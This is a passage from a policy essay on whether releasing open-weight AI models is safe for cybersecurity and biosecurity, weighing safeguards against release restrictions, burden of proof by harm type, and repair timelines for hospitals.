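In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his early-autumn argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and little had visibly changed in the month after its release. Then, in "Black October", a wave of serious flaws was disclosed in widely used software. Lambert largely stands by his view but is now nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repair.

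Neither the quiet month nor Black October settles whether safeguards can replace limits on release. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and defenders as well as attackers find flaws that lead to disclosures. A better test would be to count confirmed attacks in which investigators recovered an open-weight model, and estimate how many would have been prevented if the model had been hosted instead.

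These camps disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports keeping the most capable models closed for months or longer, and AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside testing before release. They disagree mainly over what to do when there is little evidence. It seems reasonable to let the answer depend on the harm. For fraud, where most losses can be repaid, those who want a restriction should have to show that it is needed, but for a pandemic, the developer should have to show that release is safe.

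### When one measure becomes an excuse for neglecting the other

Some critics fear that developers will use talk of safeguards as an excuse to publish dangerous models, leaving hospitals, volunteers and victims to deal with the harm. The best protection against this is to count only safeguards that already work. The new American rules on DNA orders, for instance, don't take full effect until October 2027, so they can't justify publishing a model in January 2027.

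A developer that relies on a safeguard should state in writing who operates it, what share of cases it covers and what evidence shows that it works. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could require developers to have outsiders test their models, share the results with bodies such as AISI, and document their reasons for release. Including the information about safeguards in that document would take little extra work. The organisations that run the safeguards should be able to object before the weights are released, since they know best whether they can cope.

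The opposite worry is that a government that restricts a model will feel safe and stop preparing. If open-weight models usually catch up in four to seven months, as AISI's figures suggest, every restriction should come with a list of repairs to finish in about four months, a budget for them and a named person in charge. If only a fifth of the listed hospitals have replaced their most exposed equipment by then, extending the restriction may still help a little, but it won't bind developers abroad, so the government should also send engineers and money to the other hospitals.
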